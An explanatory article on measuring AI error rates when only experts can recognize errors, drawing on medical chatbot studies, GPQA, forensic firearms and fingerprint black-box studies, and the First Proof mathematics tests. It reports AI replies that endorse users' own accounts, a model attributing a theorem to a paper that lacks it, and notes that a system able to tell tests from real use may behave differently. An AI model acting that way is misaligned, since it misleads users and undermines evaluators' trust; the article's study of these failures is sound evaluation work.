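# Measuring AI error rates when only domain experts can recognize the errors

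## Error rates, ground truth and the need for experts

An error rate is the share of answers, claims or decisions in a stated set that are wrong. For some of what AI systems produce, almost anyone can count the errors, for example by checking whether a program crashes or a column of figures adds up. In other work, only people with years of training can recognize the errors, which might include a gap on the fourth page of a proof or a drug dose that looks plausible but is too high. Measuring the error rate of such work requires human experts, who are few, disagree with one another, overlook mistakes and sometimes cannot decide. Forensic scientists had the same difficulties when they began to test fingerprint and firearms examiners on samples whose true source the testers knew.

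In May 2024 Google published a preprint on Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models. As an example of a finding that radiologists had missed, the preprint presented a head scan on which the model reported an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that died when its blood supply failed). The basilar ganglia do not exist. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) explains that the phrase combines the names of the basal ganglia, which help to control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, and that doctors typically treat problems in the two very differently. A lay reader has no reason to question the phrase, but Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google. Apparently neither the more than 50 authors nor the medical professionals who reviewed the paper before publication had noticed it.

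Google called the slip a misspelling that left the meaning of the report unchanged, and pointed out that the model had found a real abnormality. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the American hospital group Providence, called this kind of error "super dangerous". They disagree about whether the slip counts as an error and how much weight to give it, though nobody disputes what the model wrote. A study has to settle both questions before it starts counting errors.

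### Unit, denominator and severity

An error rate depends on the unit that a study marks right or wrong, which can be a single claim, a whole answer or a document. If one claim in a 20-claim report is false, the error rate is 5% by claim and 100% by document. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, a report of k claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 5% per claim and 20 claims per report, 64% of reports contain at least one error.

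Errors are not spread evenly across responses, and some are more serious than others. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with GPT-5 in August 2025, gives two error rates for each of four models, all now old. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. An o3 response averaged 7.7 correct claims, and correct and incorrect claims together came to nearly nine. If errors were independent, about 70% of responses would have contained at least one. The drop from 70% to 22% must come partly from counting only major errors and partly from errors clustering in the same responses, but the chart doesn't show how much each contributes. The choice of measure also changes which model looks worse. GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of incorrect claims than o3 (12.9%) but fewer responses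 with a major one (20.6%), though gaps that small may be noise.

The severity threshold, meaning how bad a fault must be before it counts, can change a headline error rate by more than the choice of model does. In a study in BMJ Open, researchers asked each of five popular chatbots 50 health questions, and two experts rated all 250 answers. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) led with the finding that half the answers were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) reports that nearly 20% were highly problematic. Counting only those answers lowers the overall rate by about 30 points, while the worst chatbot's rate on the broader count, 58%, was eight points above the overall figure.

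That study also shows why an error rate should be reported with its denominator, the set of items it is measured over. The researchers wrote their questions partly to push the chatbots towards misinformation, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports. This is a reasonable way to look for weak spots, but it means that "half" is a rate for provocative questions and doesn't show how often an ordinary question about vaccines gets a bad answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives factual error rates both by claim and by response, and the company warns that they do not reflect everyday use. The prompts came from three sources: conversations heavy in facts, conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors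 than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Because the relative improvement holds across three different denominators, it probably holds on others too, but the absolute rates may not.

A model can get the same case right or wrong depending on how the question is worded, so the denominator of an error rate has to specify the wording. The Verge describes how Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, showed Google's MedGemma model the same rib X-ray twice. The model identified the problem when the question included the patient's age and sex. When she asked only what it saw in the X-ray, it reported a normal adult chest.

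### Ground truth and reference standards

Measuring any of these rates requires somebody to know which answers are wrong. Ground truth is what is in fact correct, whether or not anyone knows it. A reference standard is whatever a study uses in place of ground truth, such as an answer key, a hospital record or a panel's verdict. A reference standard can be wrong without any sign of it. Shah told The Verge about a case in which a patient's notes recorded a pathology result as negative for cancer when it was positive, and an AI tool that read the notes repeated the mistake. A study that used those notes as its answer key would have marked the tool correct and penalized any system that got the diagnosis right.

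Reference standards come from three sources. Sometimes the test maker builds the test so that the correct answer is known or can be checked. A researcher who fires two bullets from one pistol knows that they share a source, whatever an examiner later concludes. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a collection of unsolved mathematics problems for which a computer program can check any proposed solution, so the research group can score answers that no human knew beforehand. In other cases the correct answer becomes known later, when a biopsy shows what the shadow on a scan was or the date of a forecast arrives. For most open-ended professional work, neither method is possible, and researchers rely on expert opinion. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded proofs written by AI systems by the same criteria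 that they applied to the students' proofs.

Expert opinion is the weakest of these sources of ground truth, because an expert can be wrong for the same reasons as the system under test. It is also by far the most widely applicable. The obvious way to make it cheaper is to replace the experts with non-experts.

### Can non-experts do the judging?

The best-known evidence of the need for experts comes from GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023. Domain experts wrote the questions so that a web search would not give the answers away. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field spent more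 than half an hour per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing.

Non-experts who spent half an hour on each GPQA question with full web access scored only nine points above chance. GPQA didn't test whether they could mark someone else's answers, which may be easier, but they are unlikely to do so reliably. Experts disagreed with the answer key about a third of the time, so either they erred often or some of the key was wrong, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

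GPQA is now obsolete as a test of AI. Most developers report scores on a subset called Diamond, which consists of 198 questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, at most one of three non-experts did. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark appeared. Vals AI has since stopped running it on new models, with the top score at 95.45%, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, or about seven wrong answers. The Artificial Analysis page also lists human scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts beside Diamond, but those scores are for the full set of 448 questions. This matters because the way Diamond questions were selected raises experts' scores and lowers non-experts' scores.

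Because such tests have become saturated, Epoch AI suggests that evaluators could accept tasks whose results are hard to grade and borrow the judging practices that professions already use. Evaluators who do this will need more expert judges than they did when a multiple-choice answer key was enough.

More direct evidence comes from studies in which lay people and experts rate the same AI output. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected GPT-5.6's replies to people who had written on Reddit about their troubles. They checked the replies for endorsement, which means adopting the user's own account of who is to blame or why something happened, or heightening the emotion. Two annotators from a professional counselling programme independently coded 60 replies, and about three lay raters per reply used an adapted version of the same checklist. The lay majority found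 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked, or 60%. They agreed with the annotators on 86% of the cases where endorsement was absent, so their errors were mostly missed endorsements, even though the checklist told them what to look for. Their ratings of overall helpfulness did not reveal the difference either. Replies in the voice of a friend endorsed more than replies in the voice of a therapist, but the two scored 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

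Endorsement is not a factual error, and the trained annotators' agreement on it beyond chance was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect, so the 30 instances are a rather weak reference standard. Two language models matched the annotators' average endorsement scores better than the lay raters did, at 0.63 and 0.65 against 0.41 for the lay average. Automated graders may therefore be a better substitute for experts than lay people are, though experts were needed to establish this.

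The pattern is similar with medical facts. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 non-experts answers from doctors and from GPT-3, a very old model. Physicians had sorted the GPT-3 answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the participants found the inaccurate ones valid and trustworthy. Fluency seems to be part of the problem, and there is little reason to think that the smoother prose of newer models has made errors easier to recognize. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which AI explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady despite bad advice.

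The measured error rate for the same set of AI answers can range from about a third to more than half depending on who evaluates them. It can also fall and then rise as the evaluators' expertise increases. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of expertise judged the same 70 ChatGPT answers to questions about medicines. The beginner-level evaluation found wrong facts in 32 answers (45.7%), the advanced in 23 (32.9%) and the expert in 39 (55.7%). The expert evaluation also found the highest error rate in answers written by physicians, 17.1% compared with 5.7% at beginner level. A plausible explanation is that beginners flag facts that are merely unfamiliar while experts flag facts that are wrong, but the counts alone cannot confirm this.

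Lay judges are good enough for some tasks. The thesis *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowds of non-experts often agree with professional fact-checkers about public statements, particularly once their verdicts are pooled. Anyone can find evidence on such statements by searching, which GPQA was designed to prevent. Lay verdicts may also suffice for ranking. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened domain experts as judges of which AI answer was better. The two groups often disagreed on individual items but put the models in the same order, though according to the study the order would probably shift on a leaderboard with more than a handful of models. Averaging does not correct an error rate in the same way, because the rate is a count of verdicts on single items. If lay people miss errors more often than they raise false alarms, their count will be too low however many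 of them take part.

### What a small sample can establish

Expert time is expensive, so studies with expert judges tend to be small, and a small sample leaves a wide range of possible rates. The usual way to express that range is a 95% confidence interval. The method that produces it would, over many repetitions of the study, capture the true rate about 95 times in 100. For a proportion p observed in n cases, a good general choice is the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96:

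(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Lay raters detected 18 of 30 instances, an estimated detection rate of 60%. Chi and colleagues calculated an interval of 42% to 75% for this rate, so the true rate may be below one half or as high as three quarters.

When experts find no errors in a sample of answers, the observed error rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a value very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This result is known as the rule of three. The upper bound is about 10% after 30 independent answers with no errors, and about 1% after 300. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 such answers, which an expert would need 750 hours to read at 15 minutes each.

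The 1% bound assumes that the 300 answers are independent. If they are instead ten attempts at each of 30 questions, and the model always gets a question right when it knows the answer, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than 300, and the bound is closer to 10% than 1%. The answers must also be drawn at random from the population the claim is about, because otherwise the bound applies to a different population.

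The rule also assumes that the judges catch every error. If they catch only 60%, the rate at which the lay majority spotted endorsement, finding no errors in 300 cases bounds the true error rate at about 1.7% instead of 1%. If readers catch almost no errors, as happened with the basilar ganglia, finding none puts almost no limit on the true rate, however many cases they check.

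## Forensic black-box studies

Anyone who relies on expert readers needs to know how often they are wrong. Forensic scientists have published large tests of their own experts since 2011. A forensic examiner decides whether two marks share a source, such as whether a smudged print from a crime scene came from a suspect's finger or whether a particular pistol fired a bullet. Examiners make these decisions by eye and judgment, and in real cases nobody has an answer key to check them against.

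### Why courts wanted error rates

American courts have admitted firearms testimony for about a century. For many years judges decided whether an examiner was qualified from their training and years of practice (Scurich and Albright, 2026, *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*). In 1993 the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision gave federal judges a list of factors to weigh before admitting scientific testimony, including the method's known or potential error rate. In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, found that too few studies existed to show how reliable firearms examination was, and called for research on accuracy throughout forensic science.

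In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) set criteria for validating forensic methods. It defined a method as having "foundational validity" when empirical studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. For methods that rest on human judgment, PCAST wanted the evidence to come from black-box studies, which score examiners' conclusions against known answers without considering how the examiners reached them. It also wanted more than one such study per method, run by or with outsiders who had no stake in the result. PCAST found that fingerprint comparison met this standard but firearms examination did not, because it accepted only one firearms study as properly designed, a test of 218 examiners on cartridge cases by the Ames Laboratory in Iowa. The Department of Justice later disputed that black-box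 studies are the only way to validate such methods.

Some judges have taken the criticism seriously. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) describes a murder case in Washington, D.C., in which an examiner had conclusively identified the defendant's pistol as the source of a cartridge case. After hearing experts and reviewing the published studies, Judge Edelman found too little evidence that examiners can reliably make such an identification.

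### How the design works

FBI researchers began to design a large firearms study in 2012 and carried it out with the Ames Laboratory. The 2009 report, court challenges under *Daubert* and criticism of earlier firearms studies had prompted the work. Monson, Smith and Bajic (2022) explain each choice in *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study*.

A gun barrel scores fine lines into a bullet, and the firing pin and breech leave marks on the cartridge case. Guns of one model share features such as caliber and the number of grooves in the barrel, so these features can only rule a gun out. To identify a particular gun, examiners place two specimens side by side under a comparison microscope and judge whether the finer marks are in "sufficient agreement", a standard with no numerical definition. They report identification (same gun), elimination (different guns), one of three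 grades of inconclusive, or unsuitable for comparison. A false positive is an identification of items from different guns, and a false negative is an elimination of items from the same gun.

To get items of known origin, FBI staff first test-fired about 28,250 rounds, collected the bullets and cartridge cases, and recorded which gun had produced each one. The organizers deliberately made the comparisons difficult. Most of the guns had parts made one after another on the production line, which leaves them with very similar marks, and the ammunition was steel, which takes marks less well than brass. The comparisons had to be hard enough to produce some errors, but not so hard that examiners would answer "inconclusive" throughout.

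Each comparison set in the FBI/Ames study held one questioned item and two reference items from a single gun, and was independent of the other sets in its packet. The design was open, so a questioned item might have no match. Many earlier studies used closed sets, in which every questioned bullet matched something in the packet. An examiner can get a perfect score on a closed set by always choosing the closest candidate, so the score is weak evidence of how often examiners declare false matches. About a third of the FBI/Ames sets were true matches, and the share varied from packet to packet.

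Ames staff labeled, mailed and scored the specimens, and FBI examiners could not take part. The study was still only partly separate from the FBI, which paid for it, supplied the guns and employed the three people who wrote the main accuracy paper. The blinding was also partial. Participating examiners did not know which sets matched, and the people who corresponded with them had no information about individual specimens, but the examiners knew they were in a study because US law requires human subjects to give informed consent.

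Two further rounds measured consistency. After an examiner returned a packet, Ames staff removed any markings and sent the same specimens out again under new labels. Some went back to the same examiner, with at least one other mailing in between, to measure repeatability, which is whether one person reaches the same decision twice. Others went to a different examiner to measure reproducibility, which is whether two people reach the same decision. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, but when decisions about the same specimens differ, they cannot all be right.

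### The fingerprint study

The FBI had already tried this approach on fingerprints, with the research organization Noblis. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports a test in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 of 744 pairs of prints. Each pair combined a latent print, the kind left by accident at a crime scene, with a clean print taken under controlled conditions. To find difficult non-matching pairs, the researchers searched an FBI database covering 580 million fingers for lookalikes.

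The false-positive rate was 0.1%, counting only non-matching pairs in which the examiner had already judged the latent print good enough to support an identification. The false-negative rate was 7.5%, counting all comparisons of matching pairs. Most examiners (85%) made at least one false negative, and about half of the matching pairs produced one.

About seven months later, the researchers retested 72 of the examiners on 25 pairs each, without telling them they had seen the pairs before. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that the examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions (the fingerprint term for eliminations). Most of the decisions that changed became inconclusive. Examiners repeated 30% of their false negatives and none of the four false positives that were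 retested. In the original test, no two examiners had made a false positive on the same pair.

These results suggest that an independent second examiner would catch most false identifications. But the results include only four retests of false positives. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, zero repeats in four retests is compatible with a true repeat rate of up to 53%.

### The FBI/Ames firearms study

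Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) give the full size of the firearms study as 20,130 comparisons by 173 volunteers, of which 8,640 went to measuring accuracy. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, published the accuracy results:

| | Errors | Comparisons | Raw rate | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, bullets | 20 | 2,842 | 0.70% | 0.656% | 0.305–1.42% |
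| False positives, cartridge cases | 26 | 2,835 | 0.92% | 0.933% | 0.548–1.57% |
| False negatives, bullets | 41 | 1,405 | 2.92% | 2.87% | 1.89–4.26% |
| False negatives, cartridge cases | 25 | 1,420 | 1.76% | 1.87% | 1.16–2.99% |

The estimated rates differ from the raw ones because some examiners were more accurate than others. The researchers assumed that each examiner's errors follow a binomial distribution with a personal error probability, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with parameters a and b. The estimated rate is the average of the personal probabilities, a/(a + b). Allowing for differences between examiners widens the interval. A Wilson interval, which treats all 2,842 non-matching bullet comparisons as independent and equally likely to produce an error, would run from 0.46% to 1.08%, a little over half the width of the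 published one.

Error rates varied widely between examiners, so the average rate describes few of them. About 80% made no errors on bullets, while 13 of the 173 examiners made 54 of the study's 112 errors. One examiner declared an identification on 4 of 18 non-matching bullet sets.

The false-positive rate for bullets was 0.7%, but 20 of the examiners' 1,096 identifications, or 1.8%, were wrong. The share of identifications that are wrong depends on the share of comparisons that are true matches. If only one comparison in ten were a true match, the same error rates would make nearly 8% of identifications wrong. A juror who hears "less than 1%" is likely to take it as the chance that the identification in their case is wrong, which the study did not measure.

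All of these rates also depend on the decision not to count inconclusive answers as errors. Examiners gave inconclusive answers for about two thirds of the non-matching bullets.

Examiners were much less consistent than their error rates might suggest. *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023) reports averages over bullets and cartridge cases. Examiners repeated their own decision on 78.3% of matching sets and 64.5% of non-matching sets. Two different examiners agreed on 67.3% of matching sets and 36.5% of non-matching sets. The FBI authors considered this satisfactory because agreement was higher than chance would produce.

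Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*, reply that beating chance is a very low bar. They use Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the examiners achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement there would be if the two decisions were independent but each category came up as often as it did in the study. When the same examiner looked at non-matching bullets twice, observed agreement, pooled over all examiners, was 64.7% and expected agreement was 28.0%, so κ is 0.51. Dorfman and Valliant cite a scale from health research on which this is "weak". They would want a κ of at least 0.80 where someone's liberty depends on the answer.

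Kappa can also be low for an examiner who is usually right. If an examiner looks only at non-matching sets and wrongly identifies a random 5% of them each time, she agrees with herself 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). That is also the agreement expected by chance, so her kappa is zero even though she is right 95% of the time. The 0.80 threshold is also a judgment about what courts should demand, which the data can't determine.

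Many of the examiners' changes were between grades of inconclusive. When Dorfman and Valliant merge the three grades, the share of bullet sets on which examiners contradicted themselves falls to about 16%, though different examiners still disagreed on 28% of matching sets and 45% of non-matching ones. Full reversals between identification and elimination were rare, at 16 of 960 repeated matching sets and 7 of 1,855 non-matching ones. Examiners made a false identification on 26 non-matching sets at least once in two examinations, but repeated it on only two. Most of the inconsistency therefore concerned how much evidence is enough for a definite answer. This is less alarming than examiners reversing themselves, but it means that whether a defendant faces an "identification" or an "inconclusive" depends partly on who examined the bullet and when.

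### Why one overall rate can mislead

The FBI/Ames bullets came from two models of pistol and one brand of ammunition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Noblis ran a more varied study, in which 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons of bullets, some damaged, from several makes of gun and two types of ammunition. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, Hicklin, Parks and colleagues recommend against summarizing the study with overall rates, because the results varied so much with these conditions and from one examiner to another.

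In NIST's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), a working group of firearms experts identified sources of the study's errors and inconclusive answers. Older Glock pistols, whose smoother, polygonal barrels mark bullets poorly, led to far more inconclusive and unsuitable answers than conventional guns did. Almost all the false negatives came from pairs in which one gun had fired two different types of ammunition. Two of the 49 examiners made more than half of the false positives. Any overall rate is an average over the guns, ammunition, damage and people in the study, so a different mixture would have given a different rate. The working group also warns against ranking examiners by errors alone, since most of those who made no errors gave fewer correct definite answers and more inconclusive ones than average.

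Error rates can differ greatly even between proficiency tests from the same company. Collaborative Testing Services sells such tests to crime laboratories, and error rates on its firearms tests are usually 1% or less. In a 2023 bullet test, none of the four questioned bullets came from the known gun. One was easy to eliminate, but on the other three, according to Scurich and Albright, about 280 examiners wrongly declared an identification 19.2% of the time, some 27 times the raw FBI/Ames rate for bullets. An inquiry by the examiners' professional association ruled out swapped samples. Some of the examiners who erred had assumed that at least one bullet must match. Open sets are meant to remove that expectation, but they do little good if participants believe the set is closed.

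### Are all the firearms studies invalid?

The most sweeping criticism comes from four statisticians. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 studies and concluded that none can establish the validity of the field. They list five flaws, which nearly all the studies share:

- No study calculated beforehand how many examiners, guns and specimens it needed.
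- The examiners, guns and conditions do not represent real casework.
- The error rates treat inconclusive answers as correct or leave them out.
- The confidence intervals are missing or wrong.
- The analyses do not deal properly with missing answers.

Cuellar and colleagues hold that any one of the last four faults is enough to invalidate a study. Pooling the studies would not help, because they have the same faults. They conclude that the error rates of firearms examiners are unknown.

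The complaint about confidence intervals applies to FBI/Ames, whose intervals allow for differences between examiners but not for the repeated use of the same guns. All the bullets came from 38 pistols. If one pistol leaves misleading marks, errors are more likely in every comparison that involves it, so the comparisons are not independent. Researchers who test radiologists have standard methods that allow for differences between both readers and cases. Monson and colleagues acknowledge that the model of gun and the order of firing seemed to affect errors and that their calculation leaves both out. Correct intervals would therefore probably be wider than the published ones.

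The FBI authors had answered some of the other objections before Cuellar and colleagues published. They see no evidence that volunteers outperform other examiners, and they argue that their rates may be an upper bound for casework because the comparisons were unusually hard and no colleague checked the results. Another large study, *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, tested 228 examiners and likewise concluded that definite decisions are rarely wrong. Alicia Carriquiry, a statistician, agrees that the error rates are unknown, but she told Undark in *Rifling Through the Evidence* that the marks carry real information and that the problem is that examiners evaluate them subjectively.

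The upper-bound argument is weakened because the FBI/Ames specimens were harder than casework in some ways but easier in others, since real bullets pass through people and walls and arrive damaged. Cuellar and colleagues are right that no study supports a general error rate for the profession, but calling the studies "invalid" goes too far if it suggests that they contain no information. The examiners made 20 false positives in 2,842 hard comparisons, which is strong evidence that they seldom declared a false match on those guns when they knew they were being tested.

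### Tests hidden in ordinary casework

The Houston Forensic Science Center has been able to test whether that last condition matters. In 2015 its head, Peter Stout, began slipping mock cases with known answers into his examiners' normal workload. Examiners knew about the tests but not which cases they were. Anyone who spotted one received a gift card, and anyone who mistook a real case for a test paid Stout a dollar.

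Undark reports that three of the 11 examiners recognized mock samples, in one instance because a supposedly recent gun smelled too old. In 2025 the psychologist Nicholas Scurich analyzed these cases with Stout and his colleagues, and they reported that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had recognized a test. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, 2022) asked 79 examiners what share of their casework comparisons were inconclusive, and the median answer was 20%. The share has exceeded 50% in studies that examiners know about, which fits the same pattern.

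An examiner who answers "inconclusive" cannot commit a false positive, so if people become more cautious under observation, declared tests will show fewer false positives than the same people would make on the same items at work. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, argued that the Houston data refute black-box studies as run so far. Data from 11 examiners in one laboratory are thin support for so broad a claim. Examiners were not randomly assigned to recognize a test, and the mock cases they recognized may have differed in other ways, such as being cleaner or odder than real evidence. Stout himself doubts that the results generalize to the roughly 900 examiners in the country. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, called the comparison with national studies "apples to oranges", and the journal has opened an investigation into concerns about the 2025 paper. The method seems more secure than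 the finding, because a laboratory can test experts without telling them when, although even a determined laboratory cannot always prevent them from noticing.

### Two ways to apply the design to AI

When experts grade an AI system's answers, both the AI and the expert judge are comparable to the examiner in a forensic study, because both give conclusions that may be wrong. Most evaluations test only the AI and use the judge's verdicts as the answer key. A forensic study never uses an examiner's conclusions as the answer key, because its organizers already know where each bullet came from.

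When the AI is the examiner, the lessons about test items apply most directly. The evaluator needs an open design and questions whose answers are known independently of anyone's opinion. An AI system that looks for gaps in proofs should receive some proofs that have none, or a system that always reports a gap will appear skilled. An organization other than the developer should hold the items and score the answers. Results need to be broken down by field, difficulty and wording, just as the NIST and Noblis results need to be broken down by gun and ammunition. Houston's experience is also relevant. Test items should look like real work because a system that can tell a test from an ordinary request may behave differently in each.

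The comparison with forensics is weaker for repeat examinations. A model can easily be asked the same question a thousand times, whereas the FBI/Ames study had only 105 examiners left for its repeatability round. But those thousand runs measure the repeatability of one examiner, not agreement among a thousand. In the fingerprint study, no two people made the same false identification, so a second opinion looked very valuable. Copies of one model share their training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

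Like a forensic examiner, a judge of AI answers can miss an error in a wrong answer or raise a false alarm about a correct one. The only way to learn how often this happens is to give judges some answers that the organizers already know to be right or wrong. Measuring judges' mistakes becomes more important as AI improves. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, and a judge catches every error but also flags 1% of correct answers, about half of the reported errors are false alarms.

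A small panel can also miss the few judges who make many of the errors. In the FBI/Ames study, six of the 173 examiners made almost 30% of all the errors. A panel of three drawn at random from the 173 would have included at least one of those six only about one time in ten. An evaluator therefore needs each judge's record on answers already known to be right or wrong, as well as the panel's average. The evaluator should also send some answers back to the same judge, and to others, under new labels.

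Judges should also work without seeing one another's verdicts. Scurich and Albright cite the only empirical study of second opinions in firearms casework, in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. That study could not show who was right, but it suggests that an informed second opinion often just repeats the first. An expert who sees an automated grader's verdict before giving a judgment may be influenced in the same way. Judges' expectations matter too. A judge who believes that every batch contains errors is like the examiners who assumed in 2023 that one of the bullets had to match. Mixing answers already known to be right or wrong into a judge's ordinary grading, as Houston did with its mock cases, would measure accuracy under normal conditions if the judges cannot pick them out.

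## AI tests whose answers are known in advance

To get something like the certainty of a forensic answer key, AI evaluators can pose problems that somebody has solved but not published, have a computer check the answer, wait for events to settle the question, or test whether a solution helps with related problems whose answers are known. These methods differ in how much expert judgment they still need. The best documented example is First Proof, a series of tests in research mathematics. Its organizers had a human solution to every problem but still needed 30 experts to grade the AI systems' answers.

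### Solved but unpublished problems

First Proof began in February 2026 as an informal experiment. A group of mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished research, kept the answers encrypted for about a week and invited anyone to try AI systems on them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. According to Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes typical faults, such as citing a known result as if it were stronger than it is or making a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious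 calculation.

The organizers ran and graded all of the second batch themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Mathematicians contributed problems whose proofs ran to at most eight pages and had never appeared online. One expert refereed each human solution. The contributors then tried their problems on the models available in April, through a service that retained no data. None of those models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. Any error rate from the test therefore comes from problems that slightly earlier models had failed to solve.

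Four systems attempted the problems, with 24 hours each and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. The four systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from returning anything on Problem 6.

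The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees, chosen from experts the problems' authors had suggested. Most of the grading took place at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June. Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An editorial board then read the referees' reports and issued one verdict per solution.

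A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions, so passing depended largely on the line between minor and major revisions. Some referees asked where that line was. For solutions with a mathematical error or gap, the organizers told them to count the revisions as minor if they were so confident a mathematician in the field could fix the problem that nobody would need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

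| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. Of the 39 solutions, 22 failed, an error rate of 56%. If only flawless solutions had passed, the rate would have been 87%, although many of the solutions that needed minor revisions were mathematically sound and only lacked citations. Momus's nine rejections probably understate its ability, since its team found signs that timeouts had corrupted the run. ProofCouncil's score can be given as six out of ten or six out of nine. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives "six or seven" and explains that some answers were close to the pass line.

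Judging by the editors' written summaries, referees seldom disagreed about the grade. In 22 of the 39 summaries, every referee who made a recommendation made the same one. Two describe a split, and the other 15 do not give individual grades, so the number of splits could be higher. Both splits concerned ProofCouncil. On Problem 1, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other wanted minor revisions, and on Problem 8 the referees debated between major revisions and rejection. In each case, both grades would have led to the same pass or fail result. But some of these decisions were easy, because several of the rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete. The referees also worked in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions, though only for clarification.

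### One correct proof is not an answer key

In a forensic test, the answer key is enough to grade every comparison, since two bullets either came from the same gun or didn't. A correct proof is less useful as an answer key because it shows that the statement is true, but not whether another proof of it is valid. The other proof may contain an error, or it may be right even though it looks nothing like the original.

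In the second batch, Problem 9 asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, meaning a collection of objects that the coefficients count. Three systems gave correct interpretations that differed from one another and from the contributors' own, so a grader who only compared answers with the key would have failed all three. Problem 5 asked whether a certain randomly driven equation has at most one long-run equilibrium, which it does. ProofCouncil proved this with a different argument from the human one and a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reached the same correct conclusion but failed because it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", and that gap was the whole difficulty of the problem. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

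Four of the ten problems stated the result and asked only for a proof, so an answer key giving the right conclusion would have been useless for grading them. On one of these, Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result from a theorem that was essentially the one it had been asked to prove, and attributed that theorem to an earlier paper that does not contain it.

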